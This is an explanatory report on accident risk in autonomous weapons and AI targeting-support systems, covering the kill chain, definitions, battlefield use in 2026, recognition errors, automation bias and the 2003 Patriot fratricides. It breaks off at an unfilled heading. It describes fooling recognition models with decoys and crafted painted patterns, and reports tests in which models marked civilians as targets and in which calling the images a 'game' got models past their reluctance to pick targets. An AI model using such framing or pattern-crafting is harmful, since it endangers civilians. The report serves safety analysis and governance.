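# Accident risk and governance standards for autonomous military AI systems

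## What autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and accidents are

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets, assessments or plans for a person to decide on. Armed forces now use both, and both can lead to harm that the user's side did not intend. For example, a missile battery may shoot down a friendly aircraft, or a commander may approve a strike on a building that has not been a barracks for years.

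Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) but have not yet agreed on binding rules. Much of the debate has concerned who is responsible for an attack that a machine carries out. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a report by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argued that this leaves out much of the problem, because complex systems fail in ways their designers did not foresee even when everyone knows who is responsible.

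### The steps of an attack

In an attack on a fuel truck behind the front, a sensor first detects something, such as a warm shape on a road. A person or a program identifies the shape as a military truck. The next steps are to select this truck as the target from all the vehicles in view, and to decide whether to attack it now, with this weapon, given who else is on the road. Then comes the strike, including the last seconds of guidance, and afterwards somebody assesses what the weapon hit. Militaries call this sequence the kill chain. Software can take over any step without taking over the others, and four common kinds of system divide the steps differently between people and software.

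| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Supervised air-defence system | Loitering munition that finds its own target | Targeting assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Person, on video | Software, from radar | Software, from a camera or other sensor | Software, from many feeds |
| Identify | Person | Software | Software | Software and analysts |
| Select | Person | Software | Software, within limits fixed before launch | Software proposes, person picks |
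| Decide | Person | Software, unless the operator objects | Software | Person |
| Strike | Person steers | Software | Software | A separate weapon |
| Assess | Person | Software and crew | Other people, later | People, sometimes with software |

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a remotely piloted drone takes three to six people: a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer for the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike. Air-defence crews leave far more of the work to automated systems, because an incoming missile may give them only seconds to respond.

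A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead and searches an area until it finds something to hit. If it finds its own target, people make all their choices before launch. The user picks the area and the category of object, but may never know which object the munition will strike or exactly when. The results are also harder to assess if the munition has no radio link, because it sends nothing back and someone has to go and look.

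A targeting assistant influences the early steps of a strike by shaping what the person deciding sees, but it doesn't launch weapons itself. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the US military. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging within a single program. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes this as turning hours or days of work into minutes.

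### Approval, veto and activation

The easiest way to tell the degrees of human involvement apart is by what happens if the operator does nothing. A weapon that needs a person to approve each attack does not fire, while one that a person supervises with a veto goes ahead with the attack. If a person has only activated the system, they can no longer intervene. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) uses the usual terms for these arrangements, which are human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US directive on autonomy in weapons, calls the first kind semi-autonomous and treats the other two as autonomous, because a supervised weapon also selects and engages targets by itself unless someone stops it.

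Under the directive, an operator can approve a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and let the weapon attack the group without approving each target. A general class of targets does not qualify, even one as narrow as a single model of tank. This matters for image recognition because it identifies targets by class. A drone that searches for any tank of a given model is an autonomous weapon by this test, even if a person chose the model carefully. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the original approval still covers searching for each tank separately.

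The same hardware can also operate under different degrees of human control. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can complete a whole mission alone. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, according to Just Security. An inspector who examined only the aircraft could not tell which arrangement a unit had used. The degree of control can also change in flight. If jamming cuts the link to a supervised drone and the software keeps running, the operator loses the veto even though nobody ordered its removal.

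### What counts as an accident

An accident is harm that the people using a system did not intend, whether the machine, the operator, the organisation or enemy deception caused it. UNIDIR uses a narrower definition, which covers only failures of autonomous weapons that harm unintended people or harm people at the wrong time or place. The wider definition is needed for decision-support systems, because a weapon may cause unintended harm even when it works correctly and hits the building a person chose. On 28 February 2026 a US missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. US records still listed the school as a naval facility. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that investigators found that an analyst's note about changes at the site had gone unseen and that separate data systems did not communicate. By that account, the attack was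 an accident under the wider definition, although the missile worked correctly.

Deliberate unlawful attacks and foreseen civilian harm can look like accidents. In a deliberate unlawful attack, such as sending a drone into a market to kill shoppers, the user intends the harm. Foreseen civilian harm can be lawful. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, permits an attack on a military target if the civilian harm that the attacker expects is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. If a commander attacks an ammunition depot, expecting and lawfully accepting two deaths, those deaths are not an accident, but it is an accident if forty people die because the software misjudged the target's position. The US directive similarly defines "unintended engagement" to include collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

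A mechanical failure causes an accident only if someone is harmed, so a drone whose motor quits over an empty field has failed without causing one. A broken fin that sends a guided bomb into a house does cause an accident, but this could happen with any guided bomb, and engineers have long experience with such faults. The accidents specific to autonomous weapons and decision-support systems arise in the steps that people have handed to software, and in the handover itself.

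It can be hard to tell whether a real event was an accident, because the answer depends on what the users intended. *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, a Hindustan Times summary of a New York Times investigation, describes such a case. On 6 July 2026 Russian operators launched about six small drones towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front. The drones had no radio link. Near the station, the software in one of them picked a target, most likely the propane tanks it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed and hit the wall of an apartment building, killing three people. If the operators believed that the station fuelled military vehicles, the deaths were an accident or a foreseen side effect. If they meant to terrorise the city, the miss changed who died but did not make the deaths an accident. Wreckage can show what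 a drone was trained to look for but not why someone sent it there.

Enemy deception can cause accidents, because an accident is an outcome the user did not intend. If a defender disguises a bus as a missile launcher and an attacker destroys it, the attacker did not intend to kill the passengers, even though the defender wanted the attacker to make a mistake. The Department of Defense lists jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a system false signals) among the causes of failure, along with coding errors and human error. The deceiver is often to blame in such cases, but preventing them is a separate matter. Opponents in war always try to deceive, so a weapon built for war is not safe unless it remains safe when an enemy tries to fool it.

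### What armed forces use at the end of 2026

Most of the evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. The most common arrangement there is last-mile guidance, in which an operator finds and designates a target and software steers the drone through the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the link. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises an earlier CSIS study, which found that small piloted drones hit 10 to 20 percent of the time without such guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it. Ukraine's defence ministry says that its AI-guided strikes rose tenfold during 2026. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* describes the ministry's trials, in which each drone flew two kilometres and had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away. The ministry adds that a human decides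 to use the technology, which could mean that a person picks every target or only that a person launches the drone.

Some Ukrainian weapons appear to be more autonomous. A weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet munitions towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and let software direct them on to military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Such a munition is an autonomous weapon system if nobody confirms the target. A Ukrainian specialist quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* thinks operators will stay involved for years, partly because a drone that flies 200 km alone may go astray and endanger civilians or its own side.

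Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U drone can find and attack targets without an operator. The strongest public evidence of this practice is the Zaporizhzhia wreckage, in which investigators found cameras, no antennas for reaching an operator, and consumer Nvidia minicomputers whose unencrypted contents specified what the drones should attack. More recently, Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with autonomously guided drones, though this may mean only that they navigated autonomously. Nearly all of this information comes from Ukrainian officials, who have a stake in these claims but also hold the debris. One of them, a deputy commander of the air force, concedes in Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* that the extent of Russian use is hard to assess.

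Experts disagree on whether "full autonomy" has arrived, and some contradict themselves. The study behind the hit rates found no full autonomy on the Ukrainian battlefield. In its later paper, CSIS writes that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, but some pages later it writes that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Part of the disagreement comes from how demanding the definitions are. By "end-to-end", CSIS means a machine that takes a goal, plans its own route and chooses how to strike. The US directive's definition requires only that the weapon select and engage targets without an operator. Israel's Harpy, which has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets that definition.

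Israel reportedly uses AI earlier in the targeting process. The magazine +972 and the Guardian described two systems, Lavender and The Gospel, that generate and rank targets for people to approve. The Israeli military disputes this. It says it has no AI system that identifies militants and that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence.

The United States used targeting software on a large scale in its 2026 air campaign against Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons. US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Central Command figures cited by Vision of Humanity. The Decoder reports that Maven, which included Anthropic's Claude model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The similarity between the two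 first-day figures is suggestive, but they don't show how many suggestions staff rejected or how long anyone reviewed the rest. Central Command declined to comment when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked whether AI had played a part in the Minab strike, and Semafor's sources blamed people for it.

The Pentagon says its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. It revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing the change, and the doctrine now describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. US officials have not confirmed that the country has out-of-the-loop autonomous weapons. The defence secretary announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, but it is still a concept, with a target date of October 2027, according to The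 National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

The public record is thinnest for China. In January, state television showed one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, with software that lets the drones replan their flight paths when jammed. No outside party has verified the demonstration, and replanning a flight path is different from choosing a target.

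Anews observes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a given attack, and this gap affects all these cases. Two drones with identical airframes, cameras and computers may differ only in their software and in whether a person designated the target. If the Russians had encrypted a cheap minicomputer, the Zaporizhzhia strike might have looked like an ordinary one.

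### Whether the software is itself a weapon

Under the US definition, a system is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. CSIS argues that picturing an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile is misleading, because software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets to drones and determines when to strike could also meet this definition. Suppose a server picks the targets and sends each of fifty simple drones to a set of coordinates. An examiner who tests the drones will find little autonomy in them, because none of them selects a target. CSIS would therefore count any agent that meets the definition as an autonomous weapon, whether it sits in a munition or runs as the software that commands one.

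Whether a system is classed as an autonomous weapon affects which safeguards apply to it. The US directive requires realistic testing of the weapons it covers, and senior officials must approve certain autonomous ones before development and again before fielding. The Congressional Research Service notes that the directive does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Britain once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand higher-level intent, which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans for any. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suspect that Britain chose the definition for this purpose.

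The CSIS proposal is right about where the decision is moving, but its definition is too narrow in one way and too broad in another. It still requires the absence of an operator, so it would exclude Maven, where a person approves each strike, and the sort of error that destroyed the school in Minab. Yet CSIS says the definition covers any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include a logistics planner. Lundgren and Wood already consider the standard definition too broad because it covers landmines and missile interceptors, and they see the same fault in the wording that states agreed in Geneva in September 2026. They would keep a plain base definition and add terms to suit each purpose.

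A rule can also apply a safeguard to a step in the targeting process, regardless of how the system is classified. A bill that three members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026 partly takes this approach, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). For five years, it would require commanders to check every AI-generated target against a source that does not use AI. This requirement would also cover decision-support systems. The bill exempts missile defence, where machines have selected and engaged targets for decades.

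## How target recognition goes wrong

Recognition software makes mistakes that matter, so checking every AI-generated target against a second source can be worth the time. The number of mistakes depends on where people use the software as well as on how good it is.

### From an image to an attack

A camera turns a scene into a grid of numbers. A recognition model combines these numbers in many layers of arithmetic, using weights that its developers adjusted until the outputs matched labels people had given to example images. According to IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, the examples for self-targeting drones typically number in the thousands and cover broad categories such as "military truck" or "person". For each object it detects, the model outputs a position in the image, a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score reflects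 how strongly the image matches patterns associated with that label in training, and it may not equal the chance that the label is right.

The system treats an object as a target only if its score passes a threshold. In a decision-support system, the threshold determines which objects appear on an analyst's screen. In an autonomous weapon, people set the threshold before launch, and the weapon attacks whatever passes it. Lowering the threshold catches more real targets but also mistakes more civilian vehicles, such as tractors and buses, for targets. Raising it does the reverse.

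The confidence score required for an attack depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a commander considers a wrong attack nine times as bad as letting a real target go, an attack makes sense only when the object is at least 90 percent likely to be a target. A crew under missile attack may accept a much lower probability, because a missile they fail to intercept could kill them. Both calculations work only if the system's confidence score is close to the true probability that the object is a target.

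### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose a drone surveys 10,000 objects, of which 50 are real targets. Its model finds 95 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. That gives about 47 true alarms and 100 false ones, so roughly one alarm in three is correct. The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise the model as 99 percent accurate, because it correctly ignores nearly all of the 9,950 other objects.

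If p is the share of objects that are targets, r the share of targets the model finds, and f the share of other objects it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are correct is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). The table applies this formula to the same model at two thresholds. At the stricter threshold, the model finds 80 percent of targets and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of other objects. These figures are invented, but the trade-off is typical.

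| Threshold | Real targets among 10,000 objects | True alarms | False alarms | Missed targets | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 50 | 47 | 100 | 3 | 32% |
| Lower | 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 250 | 99% |
| Stricter | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80% |
| Stricter | 5,000 | 4,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

At the lower threshold, almost every alarm is right on a test range where half of the objects are tanks, but with the same software, two alarms in three are wrong over farmland with a few hidden tanks. A commander who doesn't know how common targets were in a test can therefore learn little from its result.

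When real targets are rare, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. US Patriot air-defence batteries faced this problem in Iraq in 2003, where the army had expected heavy missile attacks. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon task force that counted 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days, but only nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriots might have had to counter. A system that mistook one flight in a thousand for a missile would have produced 41 false alarms and at most nine true ones. That error rate is hypothetical, but Patriots did shoot down friendly aircraft. One battery classified a British Tornado jet as a radar-homing missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Another mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. The Patriot of 2003 predates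 modern image recognition, but the same arithmetic applies to any system that sorts objects into targets and non-targets.

### Unfamiliar conditions

The 95 percent and the 1 percent in the example also hold only under conditions like those of the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those in which it is used. Arnold and Toner (2021) warned in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that even subtle shifts make failures especially likely. For software that detects vehicles from the air, *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) lists differences in the environment, the layout of towns and roads, the types of vehicle, and the resolution, lighting and angle of the image. Infrared cameras help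 at night, but *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes substantial shifts between infrared datasets, and even within them.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test on military imagery. The researchers, from European research institutes and arms companies, ran eight families of publicly available detectors, trained on civilian pictures, on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The frames showed people, cars and armoured vehicles, including T-72 tanks, sometimes behind trees or in snow. Because the images were new and not public, no detector could have seen them in training.

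The best detector reached an average precision of 29.3 percent. This measure combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found, across all confidence thresholds, and a perfect detector would score 100. For small objects seen from the air, less than about 32 pixels across, no detector scored above 10 percent on a stricter version of the measure. Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities raised one detector's score on aerial images from 17.5 to 27.1 percent but cut its score on images taken from the ground from 26.9 to 18.9 percent.

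These figures understate what a military could achieve with its own training data, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such data remain crucial. Some of the loss was also harmless, such as when a detector found a tank but left the gun barrel outside the box. But the test was easy in one respect, because it merged tanks and family cars into a single "vehicle" class, so a detector could get a perfect score without telling them apart.

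Weather can affect which mistakes recognition software makes, as well as how many. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested drone-detection software on pairs of synthetic images that differed only in season or weather. Snow lowered the scores by 8 to 12 points, depending on how precisely the software had to locate the drone. It missed more drones, but the share of its alarms that were false barely changed. For an air-defence crew, the main added risk is therefore missing a drone rather than attacking the wrong aircraft.

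Snow also reduced the accuracy of the software in Project Maven, the US programme behind the Maven Smart System. According to figures published by Bloomberg in 2024 and carried by Nordot, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while the software did so about 60 percent of the time, falling to 30 percent in snow. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that in a Swedish demonstration in January 2026, a drone flying over a snow-covered range found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. This shows that the task is possible in snow, but one success on a prepared range doesn't provide an error rate.

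Developers can adapt a model to a new place. Fang and colleagues did this with image-generating models and improved detection by 4 to 23 percent over training on the original area alone. Developers can also monitor a deployed model for signs that its inputs have changed. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares such monitors on whether they detect the change and how quickly they respond. Speed matters on a weapon because a warning must arrive before a strike to help prevent a mistake in that strike.

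### High confidence in wrong answers

A model's scores may stay high in unfamiliar conditions even when its accuracy falls. This makes it much less safe than if its scores fell too, because more objects pass the threshold. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* gives Major General Daniel Simpson's account of an experiment that the US Air Force disclosed in 2021. The program first had to find a single surface-to-surface missile viewed at an angle. The team then switched to a second sensor and had the program look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right perhaps 25 percent of the time in this second test, but the confidence it reported was 90 percent.

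Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. A commander who had set the confidence threshold at 80 percent, expecting at most one error in five identifications, could have faced about three errors in four. The experiment is five years old and Simpson gave no sample size, so it illustrates one way a system can fail but can't show how often current systems fail this way.

More recently, *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026) found a related weakness in models that answer questions about images. It tested whether five models could recognise treatments for wounded soldiers, and whether they declined to answer when they should. The model with the highest recognition score, 85 percent, declined correctly only 26 percent of the time. Another scored 74 percent on recognition and declined correctly 93 percent of the time. The subject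 is medical and the models were fairly small, but the result bears on how armed forces buy software, because a buyer who compared only recognition scores would have picked the model that was worse at declining when it should.

### Decoys, camouflage and crafted inputs

The changes in conditions described so far happen by chance, but in war an opponent also makes them on purpose. Decoys exploit a model's reliance on appearance. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* recounts a 2020 US exercise in which soldiers and marines used an algorithm on commercial satellite images to identify an inflatable tank standing in the open. The inflatable represented a real tank, and the algorithm's success is also a reason to expect that decoys will work.

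Camouflage is meant to make recognition software miss an object. Residents of Zaporizhzhia, where a Russian drone apparently searched for propane tanks in July 2026, have begun hanging plastic tarpaulins at an angle over gas tanks to hide their shape, according to the Slovenian report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*. It isn't known whether the tarpaulins work. Even if they do, neighbours could still be in danger, because a drone that fails to find one object may pick another.

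Crafted inputs are a more precise way to mislead a model. Someone who can study the model can search for a pattern that pushes its output towards a chosen label, even if the pattern means nothing to a person. Arnold and Toner cite an experiment in which a few small stickers on stop signs made leading vision systems miss the signs. They also imagine insurgents who steal a targeting program's code, then paint "non-enemy" patterns on their own vehicles and "enemy" patterns on school buses. In their scenario, analysts order strikes on the buses.

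There is no public record of anyone using a painted pattern to fool a weapon's target recognition in war, and decoys are cheaper and need no knowledge of the software. But a defender who recovers a working copy of a model from unencrypted wreckage like that in Zaporizhzhia can test thousands of patterns on it before painting one on a roof. Many weapons may also use the same commercial model, in which case anyone could test patterns on it without capturing a drone. In 2024, a group of AI researchers warned that adversaries could easily game commercial tools that militaries adopt, according to Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*.

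### Lost links and lost position

Recognition can also fail when information from outside the image is missing. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado lacked its communications suite, which was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. The signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly did not get through either. Either the communications suite or the signal might have allowed the classification to be corrected.

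A drone that has lost its link to its operator becomes more dangerous over time, because a bus may pull up beside the truck the operator chose as the target.

Losing satellite navigation causes a different error. People often limit an autonomous weapon to an area where they expect only military targets, and in the Swedish demonstration the drone depended on a map that people had drawn. A drone that is wrong about its position may correctly recognise a truck, but in the wrong village. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U drone copes with jamming by comparing its camera view with stored pictures of the terrain. This is also a recognition task and has the same weaknesses. *Satellite-Free Training for Drone-View Geo-Localization* (2026) matched drone images to satellite images under nine simulated disturbances and found that severe combinations, such as fog with snow, remained difficult.

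### When conduct decides who is a target

A person's legal status can change in a second, whereas a tank remains a military object whatever its crew is doing. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) explains that the duty of distinction protects civilians and fighters who are surrendering or otherwise out of combat. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands looks much the same to a camera as he did a moment earlier. A wounded man lying still may resemble a sniper, and a farmer with a long-handled tool may resemble a man with a rifle. Raising the confidence threshold doesn't help if a model has learned only the category "person" or "soldier", because none of its outputs represent these differences.

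This problem has been limited because armed forces have used autonomous weapons mainly against things that are military by nature, such as missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Sari (2026) expects machine learning to widen the range of targets and settings. The safety record of missile interceptors would then be little guide to the safety of a drone that targets people in a town.

*Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models that can describe a scene and answer questions about it, and so might seem better suited to judging conduct. The best models of the time scored about 55 to 65 percent on one of the datasets, and asking them to reason step by step usually added a few points.

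Much newer models did poorly in tests that Vals, a San Francisco AI evaluation company, published in November 2026. Vals asked 14 models to mark military targets in mostly synthetic drone images from about 200 camera positions on a battlefield resembling eastern Ukraine. According to the Albanian report *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, some models repeatedly marked ambulances and medics treating the wounded. Models also failed to treat journalists in press vests and soldiers with raised hands as protected.

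In a second test, Vals showed the models real satellite images of Minab, the Iranian town where a US missile hit a school in February. The images, from 2024 and 2025, showed a wall between the school and the neighbouring military compound. A model failed if its box covered the school or its marked point fell inside the building's outline, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 runs, the most of any model, and that OpenAI's models never did.

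OpenAI's clean result does not show that its models recognised the school. When Vals told the models that the same images came from a game, three OpenAI models marked the school 9, 11 and 13 times, so the earlier zeros probably came partly from reluctance to pick targets at all. The drone scenes showed a similar pattern, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra marking at least one target in 6 percent of ordinary runs and 92 percent of "game" runs. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zekada korkutan sonuç! Sivilleri ve ambulansları askeri hedef olarak işaretledi* notes that these figures measure willingness to mark a target, not how often the target was a civilian.

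Vals tested commercial models without the legal checks and human review of a real targeting process. General-purpose models are still too slow to steer a drone in its final seconds. Vals sees a more immediate risk in using them to label combat footage, which developers then use to train the smaller models that run on drones, according to UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets*. If the large model labels medics as soldiers, the smaller model will learn to do the same.

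Human operators also misread images. In Gaza in July 2014, Israeli drone operators identified several figures as Hamas operatives, and the attack that followed killed four children and injured four more. *Above the law* (2023) reports that a military investigation blamed the error on misinterpretation of the drone video. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* that more accurate recognition software could reduce misidentification, which it called the leading cause of inadvertent engagements.

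There is some evidence that analysts and software are more precise together than either is alone. In a US test that Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2021, software alone achieved 44 percent precision and analysts alone about 85 percent. When software suggested where to look and analysts checked the results, precision exceeded 95 percent, and the work took about one hour instead of more than five. The test does not support letting software attack on its own, because the gain depended on analysts actually checking the results, which operators under pressure often fail to do.

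### The comparison with self-driving cars

Armed forces publish very little about how their recognition software performs. Cummings, an engineering professor and former navy pilot, therefore looks at self-driving cars, whose operators must report crashes to the US road-safety regulator. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, sorts the crashes in California in 2023 into four groups.

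| Cause | Share of crashes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | Car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and is hit from behind |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | Another car knocks a pedestrian into its path |
| Missed detection | 10% | Car drives into a pole, a gate or a flooded road |
| Planning mistake | 7% | Car sees a cyclist but chooses an unsafe path |

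Developers had anticipated only missed detections and planning mistakes, which together caused 17 percent of the crashes. The other kinds of failure appeared once the cars were on real roads. Cummings concludes that militaries will not find such failures if they test weapons only in simulation.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car detected her and braked but still hit her. Its sensors could not detect her under the car, and it dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the kerb. The software had recognised the woman correctly but lost track of her once she was out of view. A weapon could similarly lose track of a family that walks into a building just before a strike.

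The comparison is better evidence that these systems fail in surprising ways than that they fail often, because the shares in the table don't show how often the cars crash per mile. The largest group is also partly inferred. Cummings counts rear-end collisions after sudden braking as "possible" false detections, but about 30 percent of crashes between human drivers are rear-end collisions too. Her separate argument against generative AI in weapons relies on tests of GPT-4 and other models of that time. It is now badly out of date, especially where she doubts that such models can do mathematics.

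Recognition errors are harder to guard against in weapons than in self-driving cars. Other drivers make mistakes but rarely try to cause a crash, whereas an enemy who finds a pattern that fools a weapon will use it repeatedly. A car that can't identify an object can usually slow down, and a weapon that can't identify a target can often hold its fire, but an air-defence battery that does so may be destroyed.

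The third difference is that useful data is harder to get for military systems than for self-driving cars. A car company that needs more pictures of pedestrians at dusk can send out more cars, but a military can't collect pictures of Russian or Chinese missile launchers this way, because their owners hide them. Militaries can generate synthetic images, but these help only as far as the designers know what the real scene will look like. Battlefield footage is plentiful in some wars, but it often lacks reliable labels. Car companies can also inspect the road after a crash, whereas when a munition without a radio link destroys something behind enemy lines, its makers may never learn whether the target was a tank.

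## How operators fail to catch a weapon's mistakes

Recognition software will sometimes be wrong, and the usual safeguard is a person who can refuse or stop an attack. To catch an error, that person has to complete five steps before the weapon does harm.

| Step | What the supervisor has to work out | What commonly gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Has something changed that needs attention? | Other tasks, fatigue or an empty post |
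| Understand | What is the system tracking, and what will it do next? | Data that are missing or scattered across displays |
| Doubt | Could the system, or a colleague's report, be wrong? | Training and past reliability that encourage trust |
| Decide | Is it safer to fire or to wait? | The chance that waiting will kill the crew |
| Stop | Can anyone still halt the attack? | A weapon that fires faster than people react |

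*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it. This depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes. An operator who must approve each attack can prevent even the first wrong shot, but one who has only a veto may need five seconds to recognise a fault and intervene, and the weapon can hit the wrong targets during that time.

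Scharre calls a person in the loop a natural fail-safe. But official inquiries into past accidents describe several crews who fired when they could have held back.

### The Patriot fratricides of 2003

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles shot down a British Tornado after a symbol on its radar display indicated that a radar-homing missile was coming straight at the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, explains that the computer classified objects by their flight profile and by whether they answered an identification signal. Its criteria for radar-homing missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent towards its base in Kuwait.

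Military aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder that answers radio queries from their own side. The Tornado's encrypted IFF did not respond, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. The inquiry thought the battery's poor link to headquarters might explain this.

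The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. They noticed the symbol on their screens, understood what it meant and had the power to hold fire, but nothing in their training or on the screens gave them a reason to doubt it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules.

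The crew launched the missile themselves. The British inquiry lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes, but "autonomous" here means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters.

Patriots shot down the US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala on 2 April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes US Central Command's finding that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front reported a missile too. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the threat was real.

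The reports may have matched because they had a common cause. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, explains that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks, or "ghost tracks". A second Patriot battery nearby was therefore a poor check on the first.

Accounts differ on how the missiles were launched. Central Command's summary says the command centre ordered the launch. Scharre's later book *Army of None* (2018) says that the order was only to make the launchers ready, and that the battery was in an automatic mode and fired as soon as they were. If so, the officer who gave the order did not understand what the system would do next. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) also notes that Patriot units habitually defaulted to automated settings.

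Between these two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents among the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. Training exercises had already exposed the Patriot's weakness in identifying friendly aircraft, which Ding traces to how the army and its contractor developed the software.

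### Iran Air Flight 655

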